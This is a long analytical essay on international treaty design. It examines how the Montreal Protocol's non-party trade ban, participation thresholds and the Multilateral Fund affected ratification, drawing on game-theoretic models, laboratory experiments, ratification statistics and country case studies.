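The first state to join loses 27.8, and the ban does nothing to help it. Each state that joins improves the case for joining by 0.4 for those still outside, because staying out now means losing trade with one more member and joining means giving up trade with one fewer outsider. Once 70 states have joined, the ban gives the rest a reason to join. Early members matter most because they need some reason other than the ban to join.

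A minimum-participation rule can provide one. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when 70 states have ratified it. If only 30 ratify, they owe nothing and keep all their trade. If 70 ratify, each of the remaining 30 loses 14 by staying out and 13.8 by joining, so it joins too. Barrett and Dannenberg show that under such a rule a country cannot lose by signing and may gain.

The number of members needed for the treaty to take effect can be neither too low nor too high. If it were 50, each member would lose 18 by staying in with the other 49 and 9.8 by leaving, so it would do better to leave. If it were all 100, a single state could block the treaty or demand a lot in return for signing.

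To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this threshold as a tipping point, although they don't show that the negotiators calculated one. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, about a third of the world's states. If all states were equal, a trade ban could not have led the others to join when only that many had ratified.

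The threshold can also apply to the ban alone. According to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a reprinted commentary by Barrett and others, the Kigali Amendment's trade restrictions start only after enough countries have ratified it. Early members therefore do not have to apply them to most of the world.

Some evidence suggests that these rules help in practice. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental treaties, reports a study of 55 agreements in which those with participation thresholds and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications. But negotiators may be more willing to set a threshold when they already expect a treaty to be popular, so the thresholds may not explain all of the difference.

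Paying states to join is another way to attract early members. If each state that joins receives 4, its net cost of joining falls to 4 and the tipping point falls from 70 to 60. Without a ban, the same payment would attract no members, because joining would still cost more than it returned. The payment lowers the tipping point more when the ban is weak. If each severed relationship costs 0.1, a payment of 4 lowers the tipping point from 90 to 70.

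The ban also reduces the payments needed to keep a state in. Without a ban, donors would have to cover a state's full cost of 8 for as long as they wanted it to stay. With a ban and full membership, a state that left would lose 19.8 in trade, so it would stay even if the payments stopped. The example leaves out the source of the money, and joining would cost more for members that had to supply it. The Montreal Protocol combined a ban with such payments, from the Multilateral Fund.

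Real states also join over several years, so early members have to guess what later ones will do. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model a treaty on a new technology that becomes cheaper to use as more countries adopt it. One group of countries can adopt it at once and a second group only later. Under some conditions, the first group gains only if the second follows, and the second has no reason to adopt unless the first already has. Either all the countries or none of them may then adopt the technology, depending on what they believe about each other. A ban announced years in advance, like the one in the 1987 Protocol, might affect membership mainly by changing what governments expect others to do.

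### Would the members carry it out?

When 70 members ban trade with 30 outsiders, each member loses 6 in trade. If members gained nothing by enforcing the ban, they would prefer to drop it, and an outsider that realised this could ignore the threat and wait. The threat is credible only if members do better by carrying out the ban than by abandoning it.

Leakage can make a trade ban worth enforcing even if the outsider never joins. Suppose that when members trade freely with an outsider, some of their factories move there, and this costs each member 0.3 in lost business and environmental damage. Enforcing the ban costs a member 0.2 and saves it 0.3. If the leakage costs only 0.1, enforcement costs more than it saves, and members are likely to stop enforcing the ban. Barrett and Dannenberg expect leakage to discourage a small group of countries from acting without a trade restriction, but to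 make them more eager to have one.

Members also lose less by enforcing the ban as more countries join the treaty. When only one outsider is left, each member loses 0.2 by refusing to trade with it, while the outsider loses 19.8. Members may also enforce the ban against one country to discourage others from leaving.

A larger threat isn't always more effective. The paper on collective reciprocity points out that a punishment must be credible and large compared with the cost of joining. These conditions conflict because punishments that harm the target more usually harm the punisher more too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol found its proposed ban on goods made with CFCs too costly to enforce.

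Barrett and Dannenberg's model mostly avoids the credibility problem because it uses tariffs instead of bans. They assume that a country gains by taxing another country's goods if the other doesn't retaliate, and that a country taxed first does better by retaliating. Members therefore have a selfish reason to punish outsiders. Under a ban, by contrast, a company that can't export CFCs loses the sale, and its government collects no tariff. So the model is better evidence that a credible threat would work than that a particular ban would be credible.

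### Letting players choose the tipping game

For *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) recruited 300 students at the University of Magdeburg to play for money in groups of five. In each round, every player handed in a red or a black card. In the ordinary game, a black card earned its owner 5 and a red card earned everyone in the group 2, including its owner. Each player got 10 if all five played red and 5 if all five played black, but a player who played black while the other four played red got 13.

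In the tipping game, a player who handed in a black card still got 5 but received nothing from other people's red cards. Red was now the better choice if at least two others played it. Another version took 2 away from everyone who played red, so players could get at most 8 each, and red was the better choice only if at least three others played it. Each group chose a game by majority vote and then played it for five rounds. They did this four times, and everyone could see how the others had voted.

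When the tipping game could pay as much as full cooperation in the ordinary game, 11 of 20 groups chose it at the first vote and the other nine switched to it at the second. All 20 groups then kept choosing it and reached full cooperation.

The costlier version was much less popular. All 20 groups began with the ordinary game, and ten never left it. Cooperation in the ordinary game fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last, while groups that switched were all playing red by the end of each phase. Some success in the ordinary game made things worse, because groups that had it were slower to switch. Several players who never switched blamed their group for not cooperating but still recommended the ordinary game to others.

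The groups that switched might already have been more cooperative. To address this, Barrett and Dannenberg made another 20 groups play both games before voting. Fifteen then chose the costlier tipping game at least once. The other five had failed to coordinate when they had to play it, and none tried it again. Public votes probably help because players can see who intends to cooperate, much as governments might learn this from early ratifications.

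Barrett and Dannenberg see the same reluctance in the history of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Governments tried for more than fifty years to limit oil discharges directly. In the 1970s they switched to a design standard for tankers, which cost more but was easy to check, and ports could turn away ships that did not meet it. The Montreal Protocol had its trade ban from the start, and Barrett and Dannenberg compare it to the groups that chose the cheaper tipping game.

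This experiment is an imperfect test of trade bans because players who did not contribute lost all the benefit of other people's contributions, whereas countries under a trade ban still benefit from a healthier ozone layer.

### Linking trade to a shared benefit

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2019 experiment came closer to a real ban. It involved 600 students at two German universities, again in groups of five, with 20 groups in each treatment. When a group chose to link trade to contributions, players who didn't contribute still shared the benefit from those who did, but contributors and non-contributors lost their trade with each other. The students saw only cards and payoffs, with no mention of trade or public goods.

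Contributing cost a player 3 after subtracting its own share of the benefit. In half of the main treatments, a trading relationship was worth 3, so a player gained by contributing if at least three of the four others contributed. In the other half, it was worth 1, so a player gained by contributing only if all four others did.

The researchers also varied how groups could adopt the link. Under the unilateral rule, one vote out of five was enough, and nobody had to contribute afterwards. Under the multilateral rule, the link needed three votes when trade was valuable and four when it was not. Those who voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds. The multilateral rule works like a small treaty with a minimum-participation rule. Every group first played five rounds without a link and then voted four times.

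| Rule and value of trade | Groups choosing the link, first vote | Groups choosing the link, last vote | Cooperation with the link, last phase | Cooperation without it, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Most players under the multilateral rule had no choice once the link was in force, which makes their near-perfect cooperation less impressive. The more useful result is that groups learned to adopt the link. Voting for it carried no risk in theory, yet at the first vote only half the groups adopted it when trade was valuable, and fewer did when it wasn't. Players who never tried the link tended to expect their partners to behave the same way with or without it.

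Under the unilateral rule, attempts to link were common and often went badly. When trade was worth little, coordination failed about half the time and linked groups never earned significantly more than unlinked ones. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that had failed under the unilateral rule either kept the link and failed again or gave it up.

A majority vote alone did not fix this. In two further treatments, the link required a majority vote, but those who voted for it were free not to contribute. These groups did no better than those under the unilateral rule. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success requires both agreement by a majority and a commitment from that majority.

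Groups chose whether to adopt the link, so the percentages in the last two columns do not measure its effect alone. The researchers assigned the voting rule and the value of trade at random, so comparisons between those treatments are more reliable. The experiment also did not test whether a threat to cut off trade is credible. Once a group adopted the link, the computer deducted the lost trade automatically, so no player had to decide whether to punish an outsider at its own expense.

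### Unequal states, home production and smuggling

Real states are unequal, which strongly affects where the tipping point lies. If a few members account for most of an outsider's trade, losing that trade may be enough to make it join, even if most states are still outside the treaty. This could explain how a treaty with few members succeeds, and why the Montreal Protocol's threshold was based on consumption as well as the number of countries.

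Differences between states can also keep some of them out permanently. In the example, a state can lose at most 19.8 from a ban. A state that would have to give up something worth 25, such as a weapon it considers essential, stays out even when everyone else has joined, as does a state that trades very little. There can still be two stable outcomes, but the upper one may include almost all states instead of all of them.

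Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied a world with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change harms them. They found that threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how different the groups were and on other assumptions. In some cases the threat would have held a global agreement together, but members had no reason to carry it out. Payments between members could make the threat credible in some of those cases, presumably because the countries that would lose most from enforcing an embargo need compensation.

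The example also assumes that an outsider can't replace the goods it loses. If it can make them at home for slightly more, the ban costs it only the difference. If home production cuts an outsider's loss from 0.2 to 0.05 per relationship, it loses only 4.95 even when every other state joins, so it stays out. A ban may put the most pressure on outsiders in its first few years, because building factories takes time. The assumption that outsiders can't replace the goods matters a great deal for the Montreal Protocol, whose members could still legally sell CFC technology to outsiders.

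A substitute for the restricted product has the opposite effect, because it makes joining cheaper. If a new refrigerant reduces the cost of joining from 8 to 2, the tipping point falls from 70 to 55. Narita and Wagner note that DuPont and other producers may have stood to gain more from selling CFC substitutes than CFCs once the market for substitutes was large enough. They would then have wanted every country in the treaty, which could produce a rush of ratifications much like that caused by a trade ban.

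Finally, members must be able to detect banned trade. If half of that trade continues through smugglers or intermediaries, the loss per relationship falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the tipping point rises to 90. If about 60 per cent gets through, there is no tipping point. The laboratory results depend entirely on this condition, since every player could see what the others had done and nobody could trade in secret.

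## Statistical studies of who ratified and when

Barrett and Dannenberg compared how students played with and without a trade ban, but nobody can run that experiment on governments. The Montreal Protocol had its ban from the start and every country eventually joined, so no group of countries faced the same treaty without a ban, and none stayed out permanently despite it.

However, countries joined at very different times. A World Bank working paper, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023), puts the average time to ratify the Protocol at 4.67 years for industrial countries and 6.93 years for developing ones. Countries also differ in how much they trade, and the amendments added new chemicals to the ban. Researchers use this variation to ask whether countries with more trade to lose joined sooner.

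Most of these studies use survival analysis, best known from medical studies of how long patients live. It estimates a hazard rate, here the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so in a given year. A country with a 10 per cent chance every year waits ten years on average, and one with a 20 per cent chance waits five. As Bellelli and colleagues explain, the method accounts for when a country ratified as well as whether it did, and it can handle countries that hadn't ratified when the data ended. Earlier studies tended to count how many treaties each country had ratified.

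A study of this kind can show that something made countries join the Protocol sooner, but not that any of them would otherwise have stayed out permanently.

### How one ratification can speed up another

Economists call ratifications complements if each one encourages others, as under a trade ban, and substitutes if each one discourages others. Ratifications can be substitutes when a country has less reason to act because others are already protecting the ozone layer.

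*Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner 2016) uses ratification dates to find out which of these the Montreal Protocol's ratifications were. It models ratification as a game of timing, in which the net benefit of membership grows over time and each government decides in every period whether to take part.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government's net benefit from joining starts at −10 and rises by 2 a year as substitutes for CFCs get cheaper. If the government ignores what other countries do, it joins after five years, when the benefit reaches zero. If 20 other countries join early and each adds 0.1 to the benefit, it joins after four years. If each subtracts 0.1 instead, it joins after six.

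Wagner estimated the influence between countries that would best explain the dates on which they ratified. If ratifications are complements, each one brings others forward, so they tend to cluster. But they can also cluster for other reasons. For example, governments agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which may have led many developing countries to ratify at about the same time even if they did not influence one another.

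According to Bellelli and colleagues, Wagner found that ratifications of the Montreal Protocol were strong complements. On average, countries' influence on one another shortened the time to ratification by 12 per cent, or 208 days. On those figures, the average wait without this influence would have been about 1,730 days, or four years and nine months.

Wagner then used the model to explore why ratifications encouraged one another, by estimating what would have happened under different conditions. Bellelli and colleagues list three main reasons: trade and economic dependence, concern for reputation and for cooperation on other issues, and fairness. The first seemed to matter most. They report that trade relationships account for an 11 per cent reduction in the time to ratification. If that figure has the same baseline as the 12 per cent, trade explains nearly all of the effect.

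Trade relationships can influence ratification even without a trade ban, because a country may follow a major trading partner to stay on good terms with it. Bellelli and colleagues think the ban probably made trade matter more for the Montreal Protocol than for other treaties. But they also describe a study of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that the European Union supported and the United States opposed. The more a country depended on one of these powers, economically or diplomatically, the more closely it followed that power's position, and neither power needed a non-party trade ban to have this influence.

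Countries also influence their neighbours under treaties without trade bans. In an earlier study of 258 environmental agreements, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab estimated that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. Presumably few of those agreements had a ban like Montreal's. Some of the influence Wagner measured may therefore be governments' ordinary tendency to do what similar governments do.

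Even if the ban caused all of the average gain of seven months, that is a small effect for a measure said to have produced universal membership. The average may hide large differences, since the ban could have had no effect on countries that were keen to join and brought a few reluctant ones in years earlier. Wagner's result fits the tipping model, which requires ratifications to encourage one another, but it doesn't establish that the Protocol had a tipping point, because ratifications can encourage one another without reaching one.

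Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, built a model that allows for differences between countries, uncertainty about the benefits of other countries' ratifications, and withdrawal from a treaty. They estimated it using the ratification dates of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. In their simulations, measures that make each ratification a stronger incentive for other countries to ratify bring all countries into a treaty sooner. This supports the reasoning behind trade bans, though a real ban may not work as the simulations assume.

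### Were the outsiders free riding?

*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) reached a different conclusion about the Montreal Protocol. It analysed ratification as a yes-or-no choice, using a correlated probit model. An ordinary probit model estimates the chance that a country ratifies from its own characteristics, such as its income. The correlated version also allows countries' choices to depend on one another. The paper rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying, but found little evidence that countries influenced each other's decisions.

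The trade ban may be why researchers found no free riding. It was meant to remove the advantage of staying out, and if it succeeded, there would have been no free riders left to find. But the result would also fit if countries stayed out for other reasons, such as a slow parliament or a lack of trained officials, in which case the ban may have been unnecessary.

The disagreement with Wagner over influence between countries may be partly due to how the two studies use ratification dates. A yes-or-no model compares members with non-members at a particular time. In a 1991 comparison, it treats countries that ratified in 1988 and 1990 as identical, while Wagner's model uses the difference in their dates.

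A snapshot could also easily miss an effect as small as the one Wagner found. The 162 ratifications that Dowdeswell counted in the Protocol's first ten years average about 16 a year. If they had been evenly spaced and each had come 208 days earlier, the Protocol would have had about nine more members on any given date. A difference of nine would be hard to detect among well over a hundred countries, especially when income and other characteristics also affect who joins.

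The choice of date also matters. The ban on imports from non-parties hadn't started at the end of 1989, so a study using that date could measure only the effect of anticipating it. By the late 1990s too few non-parties remained for a useful comparison. Dates in between are better, but the Multilateral Fund began in the same period.

Wagner's approach relies more on a theory of how governments decide, which is a weakness. If many governments ratified at once because of the same scientific news or the same offer of money, and the model doesn't fully account for this, its estimate of influence between countries will include the effect of that shared cause. So neither study settles how much countries influenced one another, though Wagner's makes better use of the information in ratification dates.

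An older argument is that the first reductions in CFCs needed no treaty. Sandler and Murdoch argue in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* that the cuts of the late 1980s are consistent with each country acting only in its own interest. National income and two measures of countries' preferences accounted for most of the variation in how much countries cut. Wagner (2009) notes in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?* that the argument rests on a nearly linear relationship between income and CFC reductions.

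If this is right, many rich countries gave up little at first by joining, and needed little pressure from the trade ban to do so. They still might not have gone on to eliminate CFCs without a treaty, and poorer countries might not have joined without the ban. The link with income is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because rich countries had more of the companies that could make substitutes, and their manufacturers could already anticipate a treaty in the late 1980s.

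### Trade exposure with and without a ban

If the ban mattered, trade should affect ratification more for treaties that restrict trade than for treaties that don't. Bellelli and colleagues describe a 2002 study by the economist Eric Neumayer that covered 175 countries and six treaties. A country's level of imports and exports affected ratification of the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, all of which restrict trade. It had no statistically significant effect on ratification of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Cartagena Protocol.

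This comparison addresses a common objection, that countries that trade a lot may join more treaties simply because they are better connected to the rest of the world. If so, trade should also have mattered for the Kyoto and biodiversity treaties. Some researchers expect trade to make countries less likely to join ordinary environmental treaties, because a trading country has more to lose from rules that raise its manufacturers' costs.

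The evidence is still thin, because there were only three treaties on each side and they differ in much more than their trade rules. The Cartagena Protocol is also hard to classify, since it has no ban like Montreal's but worried American exporters enough for their government to oppose it. Finding a statistically significant effect for one treaty and not for another doesn't prove that the two effects differ, because the second may only be measured less precisely.

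Total trade is a poor measure of exposure to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. A country that exports only oil could have a large volume of trade and lose almost none of it by staying out of the protocol. A small exporter of refrigerators would have had much more reason to worry. A better test would use a country's imports of CFCs and its exports of the products that members were due to stop buying from non-parties.

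### Ozone clauses in trade agreements

Lundberg and colleagues studied regional trade agreements, in which a group of countries lower barriers to trade among themselves. A government negotiating one has a reason to care whether its partner has ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments, because if the partner has not, the agreement would not free trade in the chemicals those amendments control. Some agreements therefore require members to comply with the Protocol or to control ozone-depleting substances.

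A World Bank database contains 44 agreements with at least one of these requirements. The earliest are the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, both of which took effect in 1994. By then most countries had joined the original Protocol, so the researchers looked only at its London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997) and Beijing (1999) amendments.

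They estimated how a country's chance of ratifying in a given year changed with the number of trade agreements it had signed and the number of those that had ozone clauses. One of their two models compares different countries, after allowing for region, income group and status as developing or industrial. The other compares each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any characteristics that don't change, and also allows for events that affected every country in the same year.

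| Amendment | Each trade agreement, comparing countries | Each trade agreement, within a country | Added effect of an ozone clause, comparing countries | Added effect of an ozone clause, within a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | +36% | +45% | +30% | +22% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | +14% | +33% | +34% | +180% |
| Montreal (1997) | +5% | +61% | +10% | +112% |
| Beijing (1999) | +8% | +48% | +16% | +77% |

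These are relative increases. If a country has a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment each year, an increase of 36 per cent raises that chance to 13.6 per cent and shortens the average wait from ten years to a little over seven.

Both the between-country and within-country models link trade agreements to faster ratification. The effects of ozone clauses are all statistically significant in the within-country model, but none is in the between-country model. Lundberg and colleagues prefer the within-country model because it removes fixed differences between countries that could bias the results.

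That model has its own problem, because a country drops out of the data once it ratifies, so the year it ratifies is always its last in the data. Its total of trade agreements signed also usually peaks that year, because the total rises over time. Controlling for events common to all countries should remove part of this coincidence, but perhaps not all. This might help explain why the estimated effect of a trade agreement on ratifying the Montreal Amendment is 61 per cent in one model and only 5 per cent in the other.

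Governments also choose when to sign trade agreements and what to put in them. A government that has decided to open its economy and take environmental rules seriously may accept an ozone clause and ratify an amendment within a few years of each other, without one causing the other.

Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the non-party trade ban explains these results, but they did not test it separately, and their estimates contain some evidence against it. Within countries, ozone clauses had their largest effect on the Copenhagen Amendment, although its ban on HBFCs put little pressure on developing countries and the HCFC ban started only in 2004. Developing countries took an average of 7.92 years to ratify the amendment, so a typical one had ratified by the end of 2000, before the HCFC ban began. If countries ratified because they feared the ban, the effect should have been larger for the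 London Amendment, which covered widely used industrial solvents.

The average ratification times raise a similar doubt. Developing countries took an average of 7.83 years to ratify the London Amendment, less than a year longer than for the original Protocol, although the original ban covered the most important chemicals. The comparison is rough because a country that joined late could accept the Protocol and several amendments together, which would bring the averages closer.

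### What happened to the chemicals

Lundberg and colleagues also examined whether trade agreements changed how much of each chemical countries consumed. For 265 agreements, they compared each country's consumption with its target under the Protocol in the three years before and the three years after it signed. They also checked whether the change differed when the agreement had an ozone clause.

On average, countries consumed well below their CFC targets. After they signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, that margin shrank by about 70 per cent, or 980 tonnes, weighted by how much damage the chemicals do to ozone. The margin for halons shrank by 37 per cent. Countries still complied on average, but freer trade had reduced the protection the ozone layer was getting beyond what the treaty required.

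Where an ozone clause applied, CFC consumption fell further below its target, while halon consumption hardly changed relative to its target. Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform showed a similar pattern to CFCs, though the evidence is weaker. The clauses had no clear effect on HCFCs or methyl bromide.

For CFCs and halons, the clauses had about the same effect whether or not countries could enforce them through the trade agreement's dispute procedure. Lundberg and colleagues point out that most countries were already within their limits, so there was little to dispute, and that the Protocol was binding anyway. Governments willing to sign such clauses may also have already planned to cut their consumption for other reasons, in which case the clauses would partly reflect those plans.

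### What ratification dates leave out

These studies compare countries that trade a lot with countries that trade little, so they can't detect an effect that is the same for every country. If the announcement of the ban in 1987 made all governments ratify a year earlier than they otherwise would have, the gap between the two groups would stay the same and the comparison would show no effect. The small effects in these studies therefore don't prove that the ban had a small effect overall.

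Other influences on ratification could make the trade ban look more effective than it was. Bellelli and colleagues report that treaties offering developing countries money or technical help are more likely to attract ratifications. The Multilateral Fund started paying in the same years that the trade restrictions took effect, and countries that used more CFCs had more to gain from the fund and from avoiding the restrictions. Substitutes were also getting cheaper, and ratification dates alone can't separate these influences.

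Ratification dates are also an imperfect record of when governments decided to join. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of 41 global environmental agreements in which developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections and developed countries soon after them. A government could decide to join because of the ban and then wait a year for a convenient time to ratify. New states complicate the record further, since most of the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union in 1991 could not have ratified in 1988, regardless of how much they traded.

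The Kigali Amendment could allow a better test, one that measures exposure to the trade ban itself instead of to trade in general. Dozens of countries had yet to ratify the amendment when Lundberg and colleagues published their paper in early 2023. Researchers could record how much each country depends on imported HFCs before the ban starts, then see whether the most dependent countries hurry to ratify as the date approaches, using countries that make their own HFCs as a comparison. They would still need to account for financial help.

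The findings above all concern environmental treaties and are a poor guide to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar study of the convention would test whether countries that imported Schedule 2 chemicals joined faster as the ban of April 2000 approached. Most countries import little of these chemicals, so there would be few informative cases. Only four states are still outside the convention, which is too few for much statistical analysis, especially since Israel, Egypt and North Korea have military reasons for staying out that trade figures don't measure.

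## Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

South Korea, China and India were outside the Montreal Protocol when it took effect in 1989, and all three joined by the end of 1992, before the full trade ban applied. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, but could still sell CFCs to them and buy their CFC refrigerators until 1993. The rest of the ban could therefore have influenced these three governments only as a threat. During the same period, the Multilateral Fund was offering money to developing countries.

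### South Korea's electronics

The OECD considers South Korea perhaps the most important example of a country that the trade rules brought in. Korean factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. At that pace Korea would have become self-sufficient in 1993, the year parties were due to stop selling to non-parties, so it would not have needed to join just to secure its supply of CFCs.

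Korea's exports were more exposed. The country sold $13.5 billion of electronics abroad in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe. The proposed ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them would have covered these goods. Korea joined in 1992, a year before the members dropped that proposal.

The strongest argument for the trade ban therefore depends on a part of it that never took effect, but the Korean government may still have been right to worry. If officials had thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of losing a tenth of their electronics exports, the expected loss would have been $67.5 million in sales a year. That is more than the Multilateral Fund's first budget, which was about $53 million a year for all developing countries together.

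Financial aid doesn't explain Korea's decision well. Early estimates put the cost of converting its industry far above what the Fund was expected to provide. When Korea joined, the treaty classed it as a developing country, so it may have hoped for some aid and a long delay in complying. It then lost that status for a time because it used too much of the chemicals per person. It regained the status in 1994 but agreed to the other members' request not to draw on the Fund.

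The OECD gives six other reasons that Korea had for joining. The public had become worried about the ozone layer. Members could get money, technical help and ten extra years to comply. Countries that exported CFCs had a reason to press their customers to join, and multinational companies had made clear that they were abandoning the chemicals. These reasons applied to most developing countries, but Korea stood out because of the size of its export industry.

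The last of the six may have mattered more for Korea than for most countries. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which saved it more than $300,000 a year. Korean manufacturers had a reason to do the same whether or not their government joined the Protocol, and once they did, joining would cost the country less.

The OECD infers Korea's motive for joining from what the country stood to lose. It doesn't quote any Korean official saying that the trade rules were the deciding factor.

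### China and India

China and India had less to fear from the ban because they had their own CFC factories and enormous markets at home. By 1989 China had twelve factories and India had four, according to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The treaty had included both the trade ban and the ten-year delay for developing countries since 1987. Yet according to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined before the members negotiated the London Amendment.

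The two countries had more than a third of the world's people, and one estimate from the time projected that they would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. DeSombre also points out that if developing countries able to make CFCs had stayed out, they could have supplied the other non-parties and formed a trading bloc with them. The ban would then have put little pressure on any of them.

At a London conference in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund to pay for the switch from CFCs, and China wanted poor countries to get the substitutes free of charge. India also thought that the countries that had caused the problem should pay to fix it. When governments signed the Protocol in 1987, industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. India also worried about having to buy temporary substitutes from foreign companies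 and then replace them a few decades later, so it pressed for the technology as well as money.

In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Fund. They also promised technology on "fair and most favourable conditions", which was less generous than the non-commercial terms developing countries had wanted. China joined soon afterwards and India in 1992.

Pfluger concludes that the payments were the main reason China and India joined and that the threat of trade sanctions also helped. In China, several groups wanted to join anyway. The environment agency stood to gain staff training and authority by running the Fund's projects, scientists had been pressing the issue, and the government saw a chance to raise its standing abroad. Joining had few such supporters in India. The environment ministry there thought a phase-out would be costly and unpopular, and two-thirds of the businesses using the chemicals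 were small or informal and scattered across the country.

The threat to trade is clearer in China's case. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. Foreign buyers were turning away from CFC refrigerators before the members' ban on importing them from non-parties began, perhaps partly because they expected it. That gave China a commercial reason to want the new technology, and the Fund offered to help pay for it.

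It is less clear what India feared losing. According to Pfluger, the Indian businesses that used these chemicals exported little. The owners of India's CFC plants may have had more to lose, since members had stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol.

### What the Multilateral Fund paid for

The Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India when they joined. The extra money came to about four cents for each of their roughly two billion people, which is unlikely to have persuaded either government by itself. But the Fund also promised to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of following the treaty, meaning the added expense of doing without the chemicals, and that promise was worth much more. The members provided another $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

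Developing countries also got a say in how the Fund spent its money. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee. If the committee votes, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of all members, including a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. Governments that suspected rich countries of using the ozone layer to control their industries probably saw some value in this influence, apart from the money.

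According to the OECD, membership grew rapidly once the members had agreed on the Fund. This may be partly because bringing in China and India strengthened the trade ban. A small country outside the treaty that imported all its CFCs might have hoped to buy them from Chinese or Indian factories after 1993. Once China and India joined, those factories couldn't legally sell to it either. The OECD gives a similar account, in which the Fund was critical to bringing in China and India, and the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for practically every other country.

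There is some direct evidence that non-parties took the trade ban seriously. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes the work of the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that handles compliance problems. Its work included examining data submitted by non-parties to decide which of them should be exempt from the ban. A government that didn't care about the ban would have had little reason to submit data. However, these countries may have been responding to the ban without joining the treaty.

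Paying countries to join also created problems. The OECD reports that some countries quickly acquired factories to make the chemicals so they could claim more compensation for closing them. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's committee eventually disallowed this kind of funding and decided not to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995. By 1999, when the trade ban no longer applied to either country, China was making 90 per cent of the world's halons and Malaysia had said it would delay its CFC phase-out until more money was available.

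### The ten-year grace period

Joining the Protocol required very little of a developing country at first. It could increase its CFC consumption every year until July 1999, when it had to freeze consumption at its mid-1990s level. According to OECD figures for CFCs and halons, weighted by how much they damage ozone, consumption rose between 1986 and 1994 from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes in China and from 2,390 to 7,000 tonnes in India, while the European Community's fell by 88 per cent.

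The grace period can't by itself explain why so many countries joined after 1990. It had been on offer since 1987, few countries had accepted it by 1990, and it was worth about the same in 1992 as in 1987. The same objection applies less strongly to the trade ban, because the ban's most damaging deadlines were still ahead in 1990 and every new member made it more costly to stay out.

It did make the ban more effective, because it increased the advantage of joining over staying out. It also gave companies less reason to move production to non-parties. DeSombre describes firms from industrial countries that set up joint ventures in developing ones to keep making the chemicals. The OECD found very few cases of companies relocating to escape the treaty's controls altogether, and credits this to the treaty's wide membership.

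Some governments came to see drawbacks as well as benefits in the delay. By 1995, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved plans had committed to finishing before the 2010 deadline. In 1997 a group of African countries complained that imports of used refrigerators were keeping them dependent on outdated technology that would be expensive to replace later.

### Substitutes and the companies that made them

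Countries may have joined mainly because replacements for CFCs were cheap, in which case the trade ban and the Fund would matter much less. DeSombre rejects the common version of this argument, which holds that good substitutes already existed when governments negotiated the treaty. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for new substitutes at the start of the 1980s and began again only in 1986, when it expected international rules. That same year the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry association, said it did not expect fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future.

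In 1988 AT&T, DuPont and others announced competitively priced substitutes for CFCs in electronics, food packaging and some other uses. Many later substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. DeSombre argues that nobody would have developed them without a guaranteed market of customers who were no longer allowed to use CFCs.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, finds that the Protocol increased scientific research and innovation on alternatives. She also disputes the claim that substitutes were readily available. If she is right, costs fell partly because of the treaty. Lower costs could still have led later members to join, but they would not be an explanation separate from the treaty.

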